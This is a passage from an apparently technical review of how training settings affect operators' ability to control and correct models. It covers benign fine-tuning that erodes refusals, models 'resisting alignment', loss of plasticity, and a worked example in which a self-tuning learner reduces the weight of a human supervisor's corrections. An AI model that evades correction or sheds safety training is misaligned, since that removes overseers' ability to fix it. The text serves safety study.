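Here η is the nominal rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm, or length, of the weight vector. If the norm doubles, the gradient halves, and a step of a given length turns the weight vector only half as far. The effective rate therefore falls to a quarter for plain gradient steps. With an optimiser that normalises the gradient, the halved gradient has no effect on step size, so the effective rate falls to a half.

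Lyle and colleagues studied how weight growth affected Rainbow agents that learned Atari games at a constant nominal rate of 0.0000625. When they held the norm of the weights constant, which also kept the effective rate constant, the agents often did worse, and in some games they made no progress. Performance recovered when the researchers lowered the rate step by step to 0.000001, roughly in line with the average growth of the weights. Weight growth in the original agents had therefore acted as an unplanned schedule that cut the effective learning rate about sixtyfold.

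To know the effective rate, an operator has to either record both the nominal rate and the norm of the weights, or keep the norm fixed. Lyle and colleagues keep it fixed by rescaling the weights to their original norm at regular intervals. For Rainbow, rescaling every 1,000 steps worked about as well as rescaling at every step, and a language model with 400 million parameters lost no accuracy.

### How harmless training erodes safety training

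Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purposes. The model's developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the examples are harmless. Llama-2-7b-Chat was trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful requests that received seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to between 16% and 24% at a learning rate of 0.00002, and to between 32% and 46% at 0.00005, depending on batch size (the number of examples per update). At both learning rates, the smallest batches produced the highest share. Longer training did not steadily increase the share, which was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0% after one, three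 and five epochs.

Later studies disagree about how much of this an operator can prevent with better settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute most of the damage to poorly chosen settings. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they cut unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.6% after training on Dolly, another instruction collection, and from 18.5% to 8.1% after training on Alpaca. At a low learning rate, more epochs reduced unsafe answers, while at a high rate the damage appeared early and remained.

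The improvement was smaller on harder tests. On prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the better settings reduced unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model's score on complicated but harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found a stronger conflict between safety and usefulness. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate made all three models lose more safety on most tasks, but it usually improved task results. A customer who chooses the rate by task accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that harms safety more. After training at the higher rate, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests on average, Qwen2.5 to 19%, and Mistral, which was by far the weakest of the three before fine-tuning,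 to 79%.

The damage can also come very early. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers followed 40 runs step by step. In the 22 that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise was as follows:

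| Training steps | Examples seen | Rise in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 9 points |
| 50 | 400 | 18 points |
| 100 | 800 | 20 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 22 points |

In the other 18 runs, the median did not rise. The results depended mainly on the kind of data. General instructions usually weakened refusals, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions rarely did. Chance also affected the results, since repetitions with the same model, data and settings differed by up to 26 points.

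The learning rate alone was a poor predictor of how much training weakened a model's safety. Most of these runs used a rate of 0.0002 and trained only a small add-on to the model. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of two models at a tenth of that rate, compliance with harmful requests was higher, between 41% and 84%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time after all of a model's weights were trained on 100 harmless examples, even though these were chosen because their updates conflicted least with the model's safety training.

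Lowering the learning rate helps preserve safety training when everything else stays the same. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for how well safety training survives harmless further training, reports that robustness declined smoothly as the rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.0001, so there was no obvious threshold for an operator to stay below. The operator can predict the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the model, the data and chance.

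Filtering the data is difficult. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can remove harmful examples but have nothing to detect in harmless ones. Adding safety examples doesn't reliably help either. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in 1% of randomly chosen examples from one public safety dataset, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 59%. With examples chosen to target the model's weaknesses, the rate fell to 14%.

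Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal signals, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer begins, however, the signals for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones, especially when the model went on to answer. The fine-tuned models still distinguished the two kinds of request but refused less often. An operator could therefore keep using a monitor built on the original model, although the probe was less accurate on requests from sources it had not been trained on.

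Refusals seem to be more fragile than general ability. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level that only slightly reduced its usefulness. If moving away from the original weights is itself dangerous, the operator has a reason to limit the distance directly.

### Limiting distance instead of speed

The most common measure of distance between two versions of a language model compares their behaviour. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

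KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where π(a) is the probability of answer a in the model under training and π_ref(a) its probability in a fixed reference model, usually the starting point. The penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model is β times this divergence.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, calculate what training with this penalty does to safety. They assume that each type of answer has a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. The fully trained model then differs in safety from the reference model by at most

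| Cov(s, w) | / E[w], with w = exp(g/β)

where g is an answer type's chance of being correct, s its chance of being safe, and Cov and E are the covariance and average over the reference model's answers. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 95% of the correct answers and 99% of the incorrect ones are safe, so 97% of all its answers are safe before training. Training shifts the model towards correct answers, which lowers safety to 96.1% if β is 1 and to 95% if β is 0.1. Cho and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require knowing the covariance, but in this example, with a β of 1, it guarantees only that safety changes by no more than 46 percentage points.

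In the experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming remained as safe as before, or became safer, on five sets of harmful prompts. The theory does not guarantee this when the reward favours unsafe answers, such as taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

A KL penalty also changes little when a rare answer becomes more likely but stays rare. If the probability of a harmful answer rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is only 0.014, compared with 2.8 if it rises to 50%. When the training data contain no harmful requests, a penalty calculated on those data does not measure the answers to such requests. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore calculates the divergence on separate safety examples. With only 20 of them, the model's harmfulness score stayed at 3.5, compared with 31.5 when the researchers used the same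 examples as ordinary training data. Used this way, a KL penalty is a much more precise control than a learning rate.

A model's divergence from its original behaviour on a new task helps predict how much it forgets elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks and measured how much they forgot of unrelated skills. Divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting less consistently. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on demonstrations, even without a KL penalty, because it reinforces answers the model already gives.

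*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but finds a weaker link between forgetting and divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both studies mainly measured skills rather than refusals, so an operator should not treat a small divergence as evidence that safety training has survived.

A trust region limits how far a model's behaviour may move from that of the previous version in a single update. The clipping limits described earlier are a rough form of it. Each update starts from the result of the last, so small changes add up. Even if a limit of 20% relative change per update held exactly, an answer with a probability of 0.1% could exceed 10% after 26 updates. A trust region therefore limits how fast behaviour changes, which is more meaningful than limiting how fast weights change, but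 it does not keep the model near its starting point.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16, a common size, has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, LoRA reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 3.7%. But an adapter limits how the weights can change more than it limits how the model's behaviour can change. Cao and colleagues used one to train the model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

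The direction of a change can matter more than the number of weights involved. *AsFT* (2025) reports that restricting changes in certain directions of weight space reduced harmful answers, while restricting them in other directions left the rate of harmful answers high.

A major advantage of an adapter is that the operator can detach it to restore the original model. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores an earlier model after any kind of training, as in the collapsed run of Tang and colleagues. Rollback can also be partial. When Kim and colleagues averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, the model gave fewer unsafe answers and stayed about as useful.

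In Cao and colleagues' training runs that weakened refusals, most of the damage had occurred by step 50, so an operator who saved a checkpoint every 100 steps would have had no undamaged version except the starting model. Retraining that model with the same data and settings would likely weaken its refusals again.

On four of the five tests, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Effect | Precision | Reversibility | Robustness |
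|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | direction predictable, size not | slows good and bad lessons alike | past changes remain | effective rate drifts as weights grow |
| Frozen weights | exact for weights, not for behaviour | blocks corrections too | no new changes to undo | memory and tools can still change behaviour |
| KL penalty | limits average distance from the reference | good if measured on the right prompts | past changes remain | a large reward can outweigh it |
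| Trust region | limits each update | slows good and bad lessons alike | past changes remain | small steps add up |
| Low-rank adapter | weak limit on behaviour | keeps new training separate from old | detach the adapter | lasts while the adapter stays separate |
| Rollback | restores the old weights exactly | removes good lessons with the bad | undoes everything since the checkpoint | the same training can bring the fault back |

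The fifth test, access, gives the same result for all six because whoever runs the training controls them. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can fix the learning rate, impose a KL penalty and keep the original weights. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can choose a higher rate and leave out the penalty.

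## Loss of plasticity: networks that stop taking correction

A network can become harder to teach even if the operator never changes the learning rate. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. A network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks well, but it learns new ones slowly or badly. The network also has to learn corrections, so an operator with full control of the learning rate can still lose the ability to correct it.

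### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Psychologists noticed the effect in small networks around the year 2000. The best-known demonstration in modern networks comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They randomly paired 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, to make a long series of tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. They reset the final layer before each new task but kept the rest of the network's weights. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so any lasting fall in accuracy had to come from the network itself.

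On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, so their own hidden layers gave them almost no advantage in learning a new pair. The linear network cannot decline in this experiment, because resetting its final layer resets all of it. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

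No learning rate prevented the decline. At a rate of 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks but ended up below the linear network. At lower rates, it improved for a while, then got worse and finished only slightly above the linear network.

Loss of plasticity can also destroy a skill the agent already has. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, an algorithm also used to train language models on human feedback. The floor and the reward stayed the same. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

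### What changes inside the network

Only the network's weights differ between the first task and the last. To find out what had happened to them, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less computation. It had 800 tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new way. They found three changes that accompanied the loss of plasticity.

Some hidden units died, meaning that they began to output zero for every input. In the most common design, a hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input, small changes to the unit's weights do not affect its output, so its gradient is zero and it cannot learn at any learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With the Adam optimiser, about 60% were dead.

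The weights also grew, which lowers the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers. Dohare and colleagues suggest that large weights can also make the error surface very steep in some directions and shallow in others, which slows progress in the shallow ones.

Finally, the units became more alike. A measure called effective rank captures this:

effective rank = exp( − Σ p_k log p_k )

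Here p_k is the share of the layer's activity that follows its k-th independent pattern (the k-th singular value's share of the total). If four patterns are equally strong, the effective rank is 4. If one has a share of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer with such a low effective rank may be good enough for the current task, but it starts the next one with many units that provide almost the same information.

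Another explanation concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) cites work by Lewandowski and colleagues (2023), who attribute loss of plasticity to a loss of directions of curvature. The error surface for a new task is then nearly flat in many directions, and a step in those directions barely reduces the error.

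None of these changes fully explains the loss of plasticity. In the digit experiment, dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, but dead units, weight size and effective rank stayed much the same. *SingularClip* (2026) adds a cause outside the weights: an optimiser's running averages from earlier tasks can push the network in the wrong direction on the current one. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on resetting networks, describes the precise cause as unknown. An operator therefore cannot rule out a loss of plasticity by counting dead units.

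### Resetting parts of the network

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy is continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing the least useful units during ordinary training. It tracks each unit's usefulness u with a running average:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ |w_out|

where h is the unit's output and w_out are the weights that carry it to the next layer. When a replacement is due, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest u new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output. The new unit starts with a usefulness of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, a layer with 512 units replaced about one every 200 updates.

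Continual backpropagation did better than the other methods on the picture pairs. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the walking robot improving throughout the experiment's 50 million steps.

Other methods reset whole layers. Many reinforcement-learning agents store past experience in a replay buffer. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers can periodically reset the last layers of such an agent and let it relearn from the buffer. *AltNet* notes that performance drops sharply when the entire network is reset. The reset network may also control the agent before relearning anything, which would be dangerous in a physical robot.

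Regularisation is gentler. L2 regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb also adds a little random noise, which can revive dead units. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes L2 Init, which pulls the weights towards their values before training, θ₀. The network minimises

error + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the pull. If the current task needs a weight, the error term holds it in place. Otherwise it drifts back to its starting value and becomes available for new learning. Too strong a pull can prevent the network from learning firm preferences. In the robot experiment, ordinary L2 regularisation kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

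Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to reset units or individual weights in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*. Their method multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the error would change if the weight were zero, then resets the weights with the smallest estimated effect. They compared it with continual backpropagation and with ReDo, which resets inactive units, on 1,000 scrambled-digit tasks. In a network with 100 units per layer, all three methods maintained plasticity. Resetting weights worked better when the network had only ten units per layer or used layer normalisation.

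The result for layer normalisation matters more for language models, because they normally use it. In a larger test with a vision transformer, an image network of similar design, resetting weights was again the most reliable method but did not fully prevent loss of plasticity. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ReDo also failed to restore learning in a more advanced reinforcement-learning network.

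Resets could undo safety training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect resets to worsen forgetting, because they erase whatever the current task does not use. If a model's current training data contain no harmful requests, the weights behind its refusals may look useless and be reset. The researchers suggest also measuring usefulness on data from earlier tasks, which for an operator would mean including safety examples.

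### Plasticity in language models

Language models are much larger than these networks, and greater size delays the loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per language. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

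Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed the languages instead of rotating them, so sudden changes of task are not necessary. The researchers fitted this formula to the start of the decline:

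T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a start at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Meta trained its Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, so it would already be past that point. But this prediction is for a model more than 20 times the size of any in the experiment, and the measured effect was small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it.

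Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem when they fine-tuned several saved versions of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters did not show this problem at up to 3 trillion tokens.

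OLMo-1B was still responsive, however. Springer and colleagues showed in smaller models that adding a fixed amount of random noise to the weights, or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, does more damage the longer a model has trained. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task. An operator who corrects such a model may get the new behaviour but damage old skills.

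The developer can influence later plasticity during the original training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with different values of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including one for safety. Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. For six reasoning tasks, the best values compare as follows with those that gave the lowest error before fine-tuning:

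| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best weight decay before fine-tuning | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A developer who chooses the weight decay that gives the original model the lowest error will therefore often get a model that learns less from later training. The company that fine-tunes the model may have had no say in that choice.

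Some evidence also supports using resets in language models. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that inactive units built up quickly in two 3-billion-parameter models when training reused the same data many times, and that periodic resets prevented this.

### Drifting back after alignment

A language model may be easy to change in one direction and hard in another. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models resist alignment training and quickly return to their earlier behaviour when trained further. The paper calls this elasticity.

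To test for resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each at three stages. They then trained an early version on answers from a later one (forward) and the later version on answers from the early one (backward). Training error was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on everyday instructions, the error was 0.167 going from the third stage back to the first and 0.235 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

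In a test for rebound, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster. Replacing the safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews produced the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text.

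Ji and colleagues explain this with a theory that treats a language model as a program for compressing its training data. They compare the pretraining and alignment data to two springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset is the weaker spring, which stretches further under the same force. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a small amount of further training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

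The experiments are weaker evidence than the theory suggests. The forward and backward tests use different answers, and the early model's answers may be easier to predict. A higher safety score also has more room to drop. Springer and colleagues' result offers another explanation for the effect of longer pretraining, which is that it makes models easier to damage by any change, with no pull towards their original behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity systematically across the whole of pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended their account to individual training examples.

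An operator cannot describe a model's plasticity with a single number. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals within 50 steps, so a model may learn new tasks readily and still be hard to keep safe.

### Two copies with the same rewards

A model's past rewards can also affect how fast it learns later. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) borrows a design from animal experiments of the 1960s. In each pair of dogs, both received the same electric shocks, but only one could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the other dogs, called "yoked" dogs, later failed to learn how to escape shocks in a new situation.

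Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In each round of a game, each copy gave two answers, choosing A or B each time. One copy in each pair had control over its rewards, with a 90% chance of a reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also received a small penalty for answering B first. After 64 updates, Schulz reset the optimiser, kept only the weights and taught both copies a similar game with new answer symbols.

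The copies with control learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the measurements during training, their score rose by 4.0 percentage points more than their twins' score. Both reached about the same level after 16 updates, so control affected only the speed of learning. The effect also appeared in a model about three times the size.

Schulz trained further copies without any rewards from the first game to find out whether having control had helped one copy or lacking it had harmed the other. The yoked copies learned about as fast as these further copies, while the copies with control gained 3.8 points more. So the difference arose mostly because control helped, whereas the yoked dogs had done worse than dogs that never received shocks.

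The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins, giving the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds while the twins gave it in only 634. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies on the same prewritten answers with the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always came after B and then A, while the other's came on random rounds. The first copy again learned a new task faster, by 8.7 points, in all 16 pairs.

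Test scores from before the new task would have been misleading, because for two of the four answer sequences in the first experiment, the copies with control started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates. Both copies had the same learning rate, but Schulz could predict the advantage from their weights by calculating how strongly a small change in the weights would move each copy's answers. Rosseau and colleagues describe this responsiveness with the matrix K.

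These were small models playing simple games, and Schulz leaves open whether the rewards have to depend on the answers or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would produce the effect. If it holds in large models, an unreliable grader would sometimes teach the wrong lesson and would also leave the model slower to learn from later corrections.

### Measuring the response to correction

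Wang and colleagues propose testing whether a model still responds to correction by applying a fixed batch of corrections and recording how much the model changes. They also suggest testing whether it can unlearn a given behaviour with limited examples and computation.

Suppose an operator keeps 200 examples that teach a new privacy rule. After training on them, a copy of the original model follows the rule in 80% of new test cases, up from 10%. A year and several rounds of training later, the operator repeats the test on a copy of the current model with the same settings, and the rate rises only from 10% to 45%. The gain has halved from 70 to 35 points, so the operator should expect real corrections to need more examples or more training steps.

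After each test, the operator should discard the copy, as in the Vietnamese test, because otherwise the model learns the corrections and the next test measures memory. The test cases should differ from the training examples, to show whether the model has learned the rule or only the examples. Testing unrelated skills would reveal the kind of damage that Springer and colleagues found. Because models can respond differently to different corrections, a single batch on a harmless topic is weak evidence of whether safety training still works.

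Wang and colleagues tried such a test on a small classifier. Training it for longer left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.5% compared with 91.7%, but the same corrections improved its results on new examples by 0.44 points instead of 0.50. The uncertainty on each figure was over 0.3 points, so this illustrates the method but is weak evidence that the effect is real.

If an agent responds less to correction than it used to, it may have lost plasticity, or the corrections may be poor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* describes a diagnostic test for reinforcement-learning agents that increases a network's plasticity without changing its current predictions or its number of trainable parameters. If the agent then improves, a lack of plasticity was limiting it. For a language model, a simpler test is to give the same corrections to an earlier checkpoint and compare the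 responses.

### Is low plasticity welcome in a model that behaves well?

An operator who is satisfied with a model may not want it to change. Low plasticity could protect the model's refusals from careless fine-tuning and make published weights harder for others to misuse. Wang and colleagues also concede that maintaining plasticity can reduce present performance, because it keeps capacity free for future corrections. They compare this spare capacity to the braking distance a driver keeps from the car in front.

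A model that behaves well in testing may still need correction later, because tests don't cover every situation, laws change, users find new ways to misuse the model, and faults come to light after release. An operator who wants to prevent change in the meantime can freeze the weights and unfreeze them when a correction is needed, but this won't work if the model has lost plasticity, because unfreezing the weights doesn't restore its ability to learn.

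Loss of plasticity is also a poor way to preserve good behaviour. The walking robot lost the skill it had, and the longer-trained OLMo-1B lost more of its general abilities during fine-tuning than the earlier version did. If Ji and colleagues are right, a model can resist safety training and still quickly lose the effects that training does have. A model with published weights should ideally resist harmful training but still accept corrections, and a general loss of plasticity affects its response to both.

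Loss of plasticity is less dangerous in practice for a company that keeps old checkpoints, because it can return to a more plastic version and retrain it. It can also train a new model from scratch, although for a large language model that may cost millions of dollars. An agent that learns continually while in use is harder to replace, because returning to an old version discards what it has learned since.

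## Agents that tune their own exploration and learning settings

An operator who sets the learning rate by hand usually picks one value, or a simple schedule, before training starts. As the network changes, a value that worked well at first can become a poor one. Many researchers therefore let a second learning process adjust such settings, then called meta-parameters, while the agent trains. The operator no longer sets these values directly, so the operator's influence depends on what the second process optimises and how far it is allowed to change them.

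### How a learning rate can adjust itself

The most common method uses meta-gradients. Training alternates between two updates. In the inner update, the agent changes its weights θ by a rule that depends on some settings φ (phi). In the outer update, the algorithm scores the changed agent with an outer loss, calculates how a slightly different φ would have altered the score, and shifts φ in the better direction:

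θ′ = θ − η ∇L_inner(θ, φ)

φ ← φ − κ · dL_outer(θ′)/dφ

Here ∇ is the gradient and κ is the step size of the outer update. The settings affect the outer loss only through the new weights θ′, so the algorithm has to differentiate through the inner update. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this scheme to train a coefficient in an agent that learns from recorded data.

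In the simplest case, the tuner adjusts the learning rate η itself, and the same loss L serves for both updates. If g is the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it, then θ′ = θ − ηg, and the chain rule gives

dL(θ′)/dη = −g′ · g, so η ← η + κ g′ · g

The learning rate rises when successive gradients point in similar directions, because a longer step would have reduced the loss further, and falls when they point in opposite directions, because the step overshot.

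Suppose the loss is ½θ², θ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so θ falls to 0.9, where the gradient is 0.9. The derivative of the new loss with respect to the learning rate is −0.9, so an outer step size of 0.01 raises the rate to 0.109. If the rate had been 1.5, θ would have jumped to −0.5, and the same rule would have lowered the rate to 1.495.

Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues derived this rule in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017), then found that Almeida and colleagues had published it in 1998. The rule needs only one extra copy of the gradient in memory. On a handwritten-digit task, they started from six learning rates between 0.1 and 0.000001, and each time the rule brought training closer to what a well-chosen rate would have achieved. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025)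 supplied a rigorous convergence theory.

### A second channel for human correction

The same arithmetic can work against an operator. The following example is an illustration and not a published result.

A delivery robot has a single weight θ, which determines how much it slows down near people. Slowing down costs time, so the task loss is again ½θ², and θ starts at 1. A human supervisor wants more caution, and the supervisor's corrections push θ upwards with a constant gradient of −0.5. The task and the corrections each have their own learning rate, both 0.1. After one update,

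θ′ = 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.95

A tuner now adjusts both rates but uses only the task loss. The gradient of that loss at the new θ is 0.95, so the loss's derivative with respect to the correction's rate is 0.95 × 0.5 = +0.475. The positive sign means the correction made the task result worse. An outer step of 0.01 lowers the correction's rate from 0.1 to 0.09525 (about 5%) and raises the task's rate to 0.1095. After ten rounds the correction's rate is about 0.065 and the task's is about 0.154, and after 21 rounds the correction's rate is half its initial value.

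Nothing in this tuner refers to people or oversight. It would treat a misleading sensor the same way, and would raise the learning rate for any correction that also helped with the task. It lowers the rate only for corrections that reduce reward, but an operator needs a separate channel for those corrections.

The operator can prevent this by including the correction in the outer loss. If the correction's loss has weight w there, the derivative becomes 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.5w), which is negative only when w is above 1.9. Giving the correction and the task equal weight would therefore not be enough in this example.

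Alternatively, the operator can fix the correction's rate so that the tuner can't change it. This stops the direct loss, but the tuner can still raise the task's rate. With both rates fixed at 0.1, θ settles at 0.5, a compromise between the task and the supervisor. If only the correction's rate is fixed, the task's rate more than doubles within 100 rounds and θ falls to about 0.22. The operator therefore has to limit the task's rate as well.

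*Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) used meta-gradients instead of a target entropy to tune the entropy coefficient of soft actor-critic. Wang and Ni left entropy out of the outer loss because they cared only about the final task reward. Late in training, the coefficient generally fell almost to zero. This did no harm, and on the hardest of four simulated robots their agent finished with a return 10% higher than the alternatives. Exploration was only a means to reward, so the tuner could safely remove it once it stopped helping. An operator who corrects a robot for driving too fast near people, however, wants the correction to last even if it never increases reward.

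### Agents that tune themselves in practice

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applied the method to 57 Atari games. The agent tuned its discount factor, γ, and λ, which sets how far it relies on observed rewards before using its own estimates. It updated itself on one batch of experience and evaluated the result on another. This evaluation used a fixed discount factor, so the agent could not improve its score just by changing γ.

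The table gives the median score across the games, where 100% is the level of a human player. The columns show the hand-set discount factor, which the self-tuning agents use as the reference value in their outer objective.

| Settings the agent tunes | 0.99 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 144% | 212% |
| γ | 233% | 268% |
| γ and λ | 222% | 293% |

A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and 61% at 0.995. Raising the factor by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 added 68 points to the ordinary agent's score. The self-tuning agents also did better when their hand-set reference was 0.995.

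Xu and colleagues had to give the network the current discount factor, γ, as an input, because its value estimates otherwise lagged behind the changing setting. Without this input, the agent scored 183%, less than the agent with γ fixed at 0.995. The learning rate and the entropy coefficient were still set by hand.

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to every differentiable setting in the agent's loss function, including the weight of the entropy bonus. One version, STACX, also trained two auxiliary policies with their own settings, for a total of 21 self-tuned settings. Its median score on the Atari games was 364%, compared with 243% for the baseline.

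The outer loss was the original, hand-designed loss plus a KL penalty that discouraged the outer update from changing the policy. The design capped each loss weight at the designer's value. On Atari, the entropy weight in the outer loss was 0.01, so the agent could choose any value from zero to 0.01 for its own training. This cap would help an operator limit randomness, but protecting against entropy collapse would require a minimum weight.

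*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler controller that needs no gradients. It trains one agent to follow 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a novelty bonus. The controller picks one policy at the start of each episode. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it favours policies that have scored well recently or that it has seldom tried. It uses only scores from the last 160 episodes, because the agent has changed since earlier ones. The score is the game's own reward, without the novelty bonus, so the controller favours exploration only if it leads to points.

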